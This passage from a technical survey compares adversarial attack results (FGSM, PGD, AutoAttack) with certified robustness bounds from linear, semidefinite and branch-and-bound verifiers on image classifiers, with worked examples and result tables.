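PGD training does little to stop ReLUs from switching inside the ball, because its loss depends on the network's output at the images that the attack computes. That output can be good even if many ReLUs switch, as long as their effects cancel. A linear relaxation can't capture most of this cancellation, so its bounds can be loose. This is consistent with Tjeng and colleagues, who counted far more unstable ReLUs after PGD training than after certified training.

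*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) measured the effect on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units. The first was trained with a linear relaxation, and a typical input made 20% of its hidden units switch. At an epsilon of 0.1, the linear relaxation failed to certify 22% of test images, while PGD could cause misclassification on 18%. The second was trained with a different provable bound, based on the network's gradient, and 75% of its units switched. The linear relaxation failed to certify 97% of the images, although PGD succeeded on only 15%.

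They also worked out how loose the linear relaxation can get. Their example has d inputs between −1 and 1 and m ReLUs whose weights are all randomly +1 or −1, and the goal is to bound the sum of the ReLU outputs from above. Each ReLU's input ranges from −d to d. When all d inputs are zero, every ReLU outputs zero, but the relaxation's upper line allows each output to be d/2, so the relaxation can't prove a bound below md/2. With high probability, the true maximum is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the linear bound grows as d², while the true maximum grows no faster than d^1.5.

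### The relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues used a great deal of computation to test whether the fast methods are loose only because they choose their lines greedily. The best convex relaxation of a single ReLU is the triangle formed by z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and the upper line. Imposing this triangle on every ReLU and solving the resulting linear program exactly gives the best bound that any method in this family can reach. Salman and colleagues call this bound a barrier and proved that solving the dual (an equivalent problem in which one maximizes a lower limit) can't improve on it either.

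They reached it by solving linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden unit, layer by layer, and then for the margin against each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, restated as accuracies. The exact search is the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit.

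| Training | Epsilon | Accuracy under PGD | Proved by exact search | Proved by the best single-ReLU relaxation | Proved by fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 93.9% | 88.6% | 76.7% | 66.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Certified training | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

For the PGD-trained network at 0.1, solving the relaxation exactly raised verified accuracy by about 10 points, leaving it 46 points below accuracy under the PGD attack. Across the four PGD-trained networks tested (the fourth had one hidden layer of 500 units), between 64% and 87% of the original gap remained. Part of such a gap could come from non-robust images that PGD failed to break. But exact search verified 27 points more than the relaxation at 0.1, so the relaxation accounts for at least 27 points of the gap there.

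In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues took ten images from each dataset and compared the largest epsilon that each method could certify with the smallest at which PGD succeeded. On MNIST, the PGD epsilon was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks from certified training. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. Untrained networks with random weights gave similar results.

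The barrier applies only to methods that relax one ReLU at a time. Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness: each layer's ranges form a box that ignores correlations between units, errors in the ranges accumulate from layer to layer, and every unstable ReLU adds some slack. Semidefinite relaxations address the ignored correlations, and branching removes the slack from unstable ReLUs.

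### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the observation that three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z(z − s) = 0

The last condition forces z to be either 0 or s, and the first two make it the larger of the two. The only remaining difficulty is the products of unknowns. The method introduces a new unknown for every product, such as z₁², z₁z₂ or x₁x₂, and arranges them in a table. All the conditions are linear in the table's entries.

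In a table of the actual products of the unknowns, all the entries come from one list of numbers. Requiring this would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation imposes a weaker condition. For any weighted sum of the original unknowns, the square of the sum, as computed from the table, must not be negative. A table that meets this condition is positive semidefinite, and optimizing a linear quantity over such tables is called semidefinite programming.

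Because the table contains products of different units, it limits what they can do together. In the two-ReLU example one can follow the argument by hand. A ReLU's output is (s + |s|)/2, so the two outputs add up to

(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (|s₁| + |s₂|)/2

The first part is x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. The second is the average of |s₁| and |s₂|, which never exceeds the square root of the average of s₁² and s₂². The sum s₁² + s₂² equals 2(x₁ + 0.5)² + 2x₂², which is at most 6.5 in the square, so the second part is at most √3.25, or about 1.803. The outputs therefore sum to at most 3.303, and the margin is at least 0.197. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, and it proves the ball claim without splitting any ReLU. For a single ReLU it is looser than the triangle relaxation, so its advantage comes entirely from treating units jointly.

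For a network with n units, the table has about n² entries, and standard solvers need memory that grows as n⁴ and time that grows as n⁶. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) puts the memory for a network with 10,000 units at about 10 petabytes.

Their own solver avoids storing the table, so its memory use grows only in proportion to n. It works on the dual problem, where each constraint has a multiplier and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. The solver improves the multipliers by gradient steps and can stop whenever the bound is good enough. Each step needs the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix, which an iterative method estimates by passing vectors forwards and backwards through the network, much as training does.

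An estimated eigenvalue could make the bound slightly wrong, so the program computes the final eigenvalue with a non-iterative decomposition. On a large convolutional network this takes five minutes, while an estimate takes 0.2 seconds. The whole calculation took up to 15 minutes per case on fully connected networks and up to three hours on convolutional ones.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* saves time by running a slow semidefinite relaxation only on the images that a faster linear one fails to verify. This works because an image is robust if any sound verifier proves it so. On an MNIST network, the time fell from 156 to 72 minutes. Verified accuracy also rose, from 22% with the semidefinite method alone to 36%, because the semidefinite solver had failed to converge on some images that the linear method could verify. Attacks showed that verified accuracy on this network could not exceed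 48%.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines fast bounds with the case-splitting of exact search. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe the procedure:

1. The program computes a lower limit on the margin for the whole ball. If the limit is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, the program takes the input at which the relaxation reached its lowest value and runs the real network on it. If the network misclassifies this input, the program has found a counterexample and stops.
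3. If neither happens, it picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
4. It treats each subproblem in the same way until it has closed all of them or found a counterexample.

Fixing a ReLU as on or off removes the slack in its relaxation, so the bounds improve as the tree grows. In the two-ReLU network, the linear bound of −0.25 does not settle whether the ball is safe, so the program splits the first ReLU. With that ReLU off, the bound is 1.0, which proves that case safe. With it on, the bound is still −0.25, so the program splits the second ReLU, which gives 0.5 with both on and 1.0 with only the first on. These three cases cover the whole ball and all have positive bounds, so the ball is safe.

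These are the same three cases that a mixed-integer solver needs. Each one is faster to handle here because a few passes of arithmetic replace the linear program, and a GPU can run them for many subproblems at once. The number of subproblems can still double with every split, so the worst-case running time remains exponential.

The calculation above wasted some information. It bounded the "off" case over the whole square, although that case includes only inputs with s₁ ≤ 0. β-CROWN puts the condition back in. Since s₁ is never positive in this case, adding βs₁ to the lower bound for any β ≥ 0 can only reduce it, so the bound stays valid, and the program then chooses the β that makes its minimum over the ball highest. In the example the bound becomes

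2.25 − 0.625x₁ + 0.625x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5)

With β = 0 the minimum over the square is 1.0. With β = 0.625 the terms in x₁ cancel and the minimum rises to 1.3125, closer to the true value of 1.5 for this case. The tighter bound makes no difference here, but on larger networks it can close a case that would otherwise need more splits. The β terms also matter for completeness, because without them the bound would still cover inputs that belong to other cases, and a subproblem could stay open even after the program has fixed every ReLU.

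Cutting planes tighten the bounds further. A cut is an extra inequality that every real counterexample must satisfy but that some points of the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN extends the backward calculation to use cuts, each with its own multiplier. BICCOS derives new cuts from the search. In the example, after closing the case "first on, second off", the program can check whether it needed both conditions. It needed only the second, because the margin is at least 1.0 whenever the second ReLU is off. Any counterexample must therefore have the second ReLU on, and the program can use this fact in every other branch.

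When a counterexample exists, a verifier can find it sooner by searching the subproblems in a good order. Fukuda and colleagues rank open subproblems by how negative their bound is and how many ReLUs the program has already fixed. They reason that a bound that stays negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real error. In a small example, visiting the more promising branch first avoided two bound calculations. On 552 problems, their program was up to 15.2 times faster than existing ones for MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster for CIFAR-10. The gain should be smaller for a robust image, because the program has to close every branch whatever the order.

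### Results on PGD-trained networks

Before 2018, verifiers had certified PGD-trained MNIST networks only against small changes, such as an epsilon of 0.05. Raghunathan and colleagues obtained the first useful certificate at 0.1, on a fully connected network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. They had trained it with 40 PGD steps at an epsilon of 0.3. PGD at 0.1 caused errors on 9% of 1,000 test images. Their semidefinite relaxation proved 82% of the images robust, while a linear relaxation with the same interval ranges proved none.

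The remaining 9% of images survived the attack but had no proof of robustness. The attack left an average margin of 1.2 on these images and 4.5 on the proved ones, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of the unproved images. Each semidefinite proof took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor.

Tjeng and Tedrake share the credit, because their exact method reached the same epsilon at about the same time. On a PGD-trained convolutional network, their method left only 7.2% of test images without a proof.

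Two years later, Dathathri and colleagues applied semidefinite proofs to convolutional networks not trained for verification. They evaluated every method on the same 500 test images.

| PGD-trained network | Epsilon | Accuracy under PGD | Proved by linear relaxation | Proved by semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (from 2018) | 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
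| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

The first row is the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, where verified accuracy rose from 82% to 91.0%. Most of this gain came from using CROWN instead of interval arithmetic to compute tighter ranges for the hidden units, with the relaxation unchanged. On the small convolutional networks, the method moved a nearly worthless bound most of the way to the limit set by PGD.

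The method did less well as networks grew. The larger CIFAR-10 network has about 20,000 units and 2 million weights, which is twice the units and ten times the weights of the small one. The gap between the proven bound and the attack result was 31 points for the larger network, compared with 13 for the small one. In preliminary experiments, the gap widened further as network size increased.

The table shows what was possible in 2020. Branch-and-bound verifiers, beginning with β-CROWN in 2021, have since proved robustness on more images for these convolutional networks, in far less time.

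Researchers compare current programs at VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven programs on 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the main track. α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds, branching and cuts described above, came first. For small networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver with ranges from α-CROWN. Its 2025 version adds Clip-and-Verify, which uses bounds already computed to discard parts of a subproblem and tighten the ranges in the rest.

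NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers called conflict learning. When a combination of phases leads to a contradiction, the program records that combination and avoids it later. PyRAT encloses the network's possible values in zonotopes (boxes sheared by linear maps) and branches on ReLUs when the network is large. All three leading programs combine a relaxation that is quick to compute with a search over cases.

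A proof or a counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. The time limits for one set of problems may total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. A program's total is the sum of its scores relative to the best program on each set, so the ranking shows which verifier is strongest but not the verified accuracy of any PGD-trained network. The seventh competition was due to be held in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

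### Proofs for Euclidean balls

Some of the newest results limit a perturbation by its Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, so the permitted images form a ball. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that linear bounds handle this ball badly because they describe each layer by a separate range for every unit, and these ranges form a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance ρ√n from the centre, so the proof may have to cover perturbations up to √n times longer than the limit.

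SDP-CROWN adds one semidefinite-derived parameter per layer to the linear bounds. In one experiment, it proved 63.5% of images robust at a radius of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, whose training kept its sensitivity to input changes low. On the same network and at the same radius, α-CROWN proved 2.5% and BICCOS 6.0%. The simpler method of multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance proved 47.5%.

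SDP-CROWN loses its advantage on networks without such training. A weight matrix turns a ball into a stretched and tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an axis-aligned ellipsoid that can be much wider in some directions. The later paper *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* keeps the tilted shape. It replaces the computationally demanding semidefinite condition with a simpler test on the sizes of the matrix entries, which is stricter than necessary but fast on a GPU.

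On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from the collection of Dathathri and colleagues, with an L2 radius of 32/255 and 150 seconds allowed per image, β-CROWN proved 12.5% of images robust and BICCOS 13.5%. The new method proved 39.5% without branching and 49% with it, in 49 seconds on average. Accuracy under PGD was 63.5%. On a PGD-trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.25, the new method with branching proved 96.5% of images robust, compared with 33% for the best earlier verifier. The upper limit was 98.5%.

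For FGSM these radii are much smaller than they look. An FGSM step changes each of the n inputs by ε, so its L2 length is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√n

An FGSM step that changes each of n inputs by at most epsilon has an L2 length of up to epsilon × √n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so a proof for an L2 radius of 32/255 covers FGSM only up to an epsilon of about 0.58/255, little more than half of one brightness level. Covering the common setting of 8/255 would require a radius of about 443/255, nearly 14 times as large. For MNIST, √784 is 28, so a radius of 0.25 covers an epsilon of about 0.009, and an epsilon of 0.1 would require a radius of 2.8.

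The conversion gives the epsilon at which the proved ball is certain to contain the FGSM image. Clipping and zero-gradient pixels shorten the FGSM step, so a particular image may lie inside the ball at a somewhat larger epsilon. Measuring its distance from the original shows whether it does. The 49% is for a different network from the 39.6% that Dathathri and colleagues proved at an epsilon of 2/255, and its guaranteed epsilon is less than a third as large, so it is not an improvement on their result. The new method also extends in principle to the epsilon-ball, but its published experiments cover only L2 balls.

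The same arithmetic applies to randomized smoothing, which certifies networks too large for any of the methods above. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability at least p > 1/2, no change with an L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 0.58, which covers FGSM up to an epsilon of about 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.4/255 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

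As Salman and colleagues note, the certificate holds only with high probability, because the program has to estimate p from samples. And it applies to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't prove that the adversarially trained network inside it resists FGSM when used on its own.

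## Attack results and proved results on the same networks

For a given network, test set and epsilon, exact robust accuracy lies between verified accuracy and attack accuracy. Papers that print both results often report them as errors, in which case the attack gives a lower limit on the exact robust error and the verifier gives an upper limit. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against an iterative attack based on the optimization method L-BFGS, then bounded their error from both sides in this way.

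### What the gap consists of

Every test image belongs to one of four groups:

- The attack succeeded, or the network was already wrong.
- The ball contains an error, but the attack missed it.
- The ball contains no error, but the verifier could not prove this.
- The verifier proved the ball claim.

The gap between the attack and proved figures consists of errors the attack missed and robust images the verifier failed to prove robust. A complete verifier can measure each part. For the PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, the method of Dvijotham and colleagues gave the best proved limit before Tjeng and colleagues found the exact result. The exact result showed that missed errors accounted for 0.71 points of the gap and unproved robust images for 5.67, or nearly nine tenths of the total.

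The number of unproved images also depends on how well the verifier suits the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports that networks trained with one relaxation can have lower verified accuracy when they are checked with a different one.

### Several attacks and several verifiers

PGD can fail on an input where FGSM succeeds. Take a classifier with one input and the margin

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.3) − 3 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

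Let the starting input be 0 and epsilon be 1. The margin falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.2 at x = 0.3, rises to 0.4 at 0.5, and falls to −0.6 at 1. FGSM jumps to x = 1 and finds the error. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches 0.3 and then moves back and forth, because the margin rises on both sides. A random start helps only if it lies above 0.5, which is true of a quarter of the ball.

A careful evaluation therefore runs several attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The share of broken images is still a lower limit on the error, and it is at least as high as the limit from any single attack. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, works this way.

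Proofs from different verifiers can be combined in the same way. For one MNIST network with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues left 30.81% of the 10,000 test images without a proof. Their verifier ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier verifier by Raghunathan and colleagues had proved robust. Counting those proofs lowers the upper limit on the network's error under attack to 27.09%.

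An exact method with a time limit can give wider bounds than an attack and a relaxation together. With the open-source solver GLPK, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues bounded another network's error between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD and an earlier relaxation had already bounded it between 4.11% and 5.82%.

### FGSM, PGD and a proved limit side by side

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) reported FGSM errors, PGD errors and a proved upper limit on the error for the same networks. They derived the limit from a linear relaxation, and their certified training minimizes a loss based on that relaxation. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled by activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

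| Data and training | Epsilon | Ordinary error | FGSM error | PGD error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.1 | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 9.36% | 77.98% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, certified | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.25% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, ordinary | 0.05 | 4.95% | 60.57% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
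| HAR, certified | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.49% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.01 | 16.01% | 62.21% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, certified | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.28% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The ordinarily trained MNIST network classified about half of the test images correctly under FGSM but only 18.32% under PGD, so the FGSM figure overstated its robustness by at least 31 points. The proved error limit of 100% adds no information, because it means only that the relaxation proved no image robust, not that every image has an adversarial example.

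For the MNIST network with certified training, FGSM alone would have suggested an accuracy under attack of 96.07%. Tjeng and colleagues later measured the same published network and found an exact error of 4.38%, which means the true figure was 95.62%. (The two papers give slightly different ordinary errors, 1.80% and 1.89%.) FGSM had therefore missed adversarial examples for about 45 of the 10,000 test images, and PGD for about 27.

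The FGSM figures alone do not show which of them are reliable. The FGSM and PGD figures also differed widely for the ordinary SVHN network, by 21 points, but they differed by less than 4 points for the ordinary Fashion-MNIST and HAR networks, and by less than half a point for all four networks with certified training.

If the proved limit nearly equals the FGSM error, no stronger attack is necessary. Wong and Kolter trained networks with one hidden layer on HAR at five values of epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.05, the FGSM error was 22.20% and the proved limit was 22.80%. At 0.5, they were 67.32% and 67.86%. At 1, both were 81.80%, as was the error on unaltered data. A network that gives the same answer to every input would produce this result, so a small gap between the two figures does not mean that a network is useful.

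### PGD compared with exact errors

Tjeng and colleagues made the most complete comparison of PGD with exact errors, on eleven networks. The first nine classify MNIST and the last two classify CIFAR-10. Their verifier spent at most 1,200 seconds on each image, so the exact error is known only as a range for networks where some images remained undecided.

| Network and training | Epsilon | Ordinary error | PGD error | Exact error | Earlier proved limit |
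|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| One hidden layer, certified (semidefinite) | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
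| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| Residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

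PGD missed errors on every network, while the verifier found an adversarial example for every image where PGD had found one. For the PGD-trained convolutional network, the verifier found adversarial examples for 11 more images than PGD did and left 300 undecided. Exact robust accuracy is therefore between 92.79% and 95.79%, compared with 95.90% under PGD.

The training loss for both PGD-trained networks also included an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The penalty probably made the networks easier to verify, so the ranges might have been wider with PGD training alone.

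Four of the MNIST networks share a small convolutional architecture and the same kind of certified training, each for its own epsilon. PGD fell short of the exact error by 0.27 points at an epsilon of 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. These figures overstate the attack's success because they include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Among correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, PGD missed about 11% at 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

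The share of the gap between PGD and the earlier proved limit that was due to missed errors also rose, from 16% at 0.1 to 42% at 0.4.

### Errors near the edge of the ball

PGD is most likely to miss an error when the nearest one lies just inside the epsilon ball. Tjeng and colleagues sorted vulnerable MNIST images by the distance to their nearest error and ran PGD from one random start on each. The attack was very successful when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached epsilon.

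Their explanation is that, with one random start, PGD's chance of success equals the share of the ball from which it ends at an error. If the nearest error is close to the original image, errors probably fill more of the ball, and more starting points lead to them.

The earlier two-input classifier, with margin 1 − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), shows the effect. Its nearest error is 0.5 from the origin, and PGD finds an error only from starting points where the ReLU is on. These points make up 38% of the square at an epsilon of 2, 28% at 1, and 12.5% at 0.5, where the nearest error is at a corner of the square.

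Robust training may create many such borderline cases. For each MNIST image, Wong and Kolter computed the largest epsilon at which they could prove that the network's prediction stays the same. For correctly classified images, this was around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1 after certified training at 0.1. These are lower bounds on the distance to the nearest error, but if the true distances also cluster near 0.1, an attack with that epsilon will often succeed only by finding errors near the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately train a network to have as many errors as possible just inside the ball, so that it appears robust under PGD when it is not.

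*E-Globe* (2026) measures the gap between the lowest margin an attack finds and the true minimum. On 100 CIFAR-10 cases, at epsilons of 0.01 and 0.03, the gap often exceeded 0.2 for PGD, while a method based on nonlinear optimization kept it below 0.005. PGD's gap changes the error count only if the true minimum is negative and the lowest margin PGD finds is positive.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

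When a new verifier proves more images robust on an old network, the increase shows how much of the earlier gap between attack and proved results came from the earlier verifier. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which introduced BICCOS, makes this comparison for five PGD-trained convolutional networks. CNN-B is a larger architecture than CNN-A.

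| Network | Proved by β-CROWN | Proved by BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

On the MNIST network, β-CROWN left a gap of 5.5 points, and at least 4.5 of those points were robust images that it could not prove robust. On four of the five networks, the remaining gap is at most 1.5 points. On CNN-B-Adv it is 10.5 points, and the figures do not show whether the attack or the verifier causes it. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* calls its results "saturating" where verified accuracy comes close to the PGD limit. If the two are equal, both give the exact robust accuracy.

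For larger networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy can be almost 100 percentage points. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, evaluated five pairs of seven-layer convolutional networks with both AutoAttack and the verifier α,β-CROWN. In each pair, one network had PGD training and the other had certified training. All figures are accuracies.

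| Data | Epsilon | PGD-trained, AutoAttack | PGD-trained, verified | Certified, AutoAttack | Certified, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | about 0 | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.83% | about 0 | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | about 0 | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.99% | about 0 | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | about 0 | 31.14% | 28.19% |

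The "about 0" entries are extrapolated from the first ten images. For each PGD-trained network, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for none of them within 1,000 seconds per image. If those ten are like a random sample, the share it could prove might still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even at 26%, the interval for the first MNIST network would be more than 70 points wide. The interval for its counterpart with certified training is 0.02 points wide, or two images in 10,000.

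When two networks' intervals overlap, we can't tell from them which network is more robust. In another test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues compared different kinds of certified training. One network's interval ran from 65.20% verified accuracy to 68.38% attack accuracy, and another's ran from 59.80% to 69.97%, so either could have the higher exact accuracy.

### Whether strong attacks make proofs unnecessary

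Proofs would add little if strong attacks always came close to the exact error. Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to expect such closeness when they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD. Several exact results at small epsilons also support this expectation. On three of the five MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested at an epsilon of 0.1, the error found by PGD was less than one percentage point below the exact error. On the certified network of Melis and colleagues, AutoAttack came within two images of the exact count.

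Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, an attack is guaranteed to find the worst case. Their proof applies to networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions, with a limit ε on the Euclidean length of the change. Each step of the attack takes the gradient at the current point, scales it to length ε and adds it to the original input, so the first step is the Euclidean counterpart of FGSM. The attack converges to the worst point if ε is below ν/(2L), where ν measures the size of the gradient at the original input and L limits how fast the gradient can change. When ε is half that value, each step reduces the bound on its distance from the worst point by a factor of three. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their gradients can jump.

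However, a small epsilon does not guarantee a small gap. On the MNIST network with semidefinite certified training, PGD fell short by at least 2.85 points at an epsilon of 0.1. At 0.3, the usual epsilon for PGD training on MNIST, the shortfall was 3.09 points on one network and at least 4.42 on another. When training masks the gradient, a gradient attack can miss nearly all adversarial examples.

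There is also a selection problem, because exact errors are available only for networks that a verifier can handle. Most of those had certified training, which may also make them easier to attack accurately. No one has an exact error to compare with AutoAttack's figure for the PGD-trained networks of Melis and colleagues. The attack may be just as accurate on them, but its results on certified networks are weak evidence for this.

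*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a more general point. For some models and safety requirements, an attack will report that the model is safe with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, even though the model violates the requirement. In the simplest case, the attack tests N random points and the errors take up a share p of the ball. The probability of missing them all is

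(1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, 10,000 random points miss every error 99% of the time. PGD does much better because it follows the gradient, but the same formula applies to its random restarts if p is the share of starting points that lead to an error. Twenty restarts all fail 7% of the time if p is 12.5%, and 98% of the time if p is 0.1%. Inferring robustness from failed attacks requires knowing that p cannot be tiny, which the attack results do not establish.

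### Reading a score based on FGSM

Some evaluations still use FGSM as their main test of robustness. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) examines whether AI agents can audit models that make medical predictions. The audit gives each model a security score from 0 to 100. Resistance to FGSM has the largest weight, 35%, and the other components cover privacy, calibration and a simple attack that does not use gradients.

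Some of the audited models are random forests or XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees and have no useful input gradient. The audit therefore fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data and uses the signs of its gradient to alter 100 test cases. It then measures the fall in AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The FGSM component is 1 minus this fall.

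XGBoost models trained on FGSM-altered data scored a perfect 1.000 on both data sets, one of breast cancer samples and one of intensive care patients. Eniolade acknowledges that the models may really resist the attack, or that the logistic regression's gradient may have been so unrelated to XGBoost that the changes were effectively noise. Random forests scored only 0.521 and 0.324 in the same test, so changes based on logistic regression gradients can harm a tree model, but they may still have been unsuitable for XGBoost.

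Even if the resistance is real, the result covers only one altered copy of each of 100 cases, at a single epsilon per data set. AUROC also depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so it would not change if the attack raised every patient's predicted risk by the same amount, although many patients might cross the threshold for treatment. A score of 1.000 therefore does not establish even the endpoint claim for individual patients.

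The FGSM component can determine whether a model is rated ready for production, which requires an overall score of 80. The XGBoost model for breast cancer scored 90.41, but it would have scored below 80 with an FGSM component below about 0.70. Two of the three AI agents received full marks on every run, but the marks measure agreement with reference values from the same procedure, so they are not further evidence of robustness.

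An attack that queries the XGBoost model directly could show that the perfect score is misleading by finding errors within the same epsilon. If it found none, someone would still have to search the whole epsilon-ball to rule out errors. That may be feasible here, because a tree model is a finite set of if-then rules and the intensive care models have only eight inputs.

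## Adding provable bounds to adversarial training

Certified training produced the networks with the smallest gaps between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy. Recent methods combine its provable bounds with FGSM or PGD training, partly to make the networks easier to verify and partly to make attacks that take little compute safer to train on.

### Lower and upper estimates of the worst-case loss

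Let L* be the highest loss anywhere in the epsilon-ball around a training image. Computing L* is as hard as exact verification, so every practical method trains on a substitute:

L_attack ≤ L* ≤ L_bound

Adversarial training uses L_attack, the loss at the image that FGSM or PGD returns. In certified training, the trainer computes a proven lower bound on each margin and uses L_bound, the cross-entropy loss with every margin set to its lower bound.

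The estimates can differ widely, as they do for the two-ReLU network used earlier to compare verifiers. FGSM finds the network's lowest margin in the ball, 0.5, while interval arithmetic proves only that the margin is at least −1.5. The two-class loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is 0.47 for a margin of 0.5 and 1.70 for −1.5. Here L_attack equals L*, so FGSM training has little left to correct. Interval training would still change the weights substantially, although the network is already robust.

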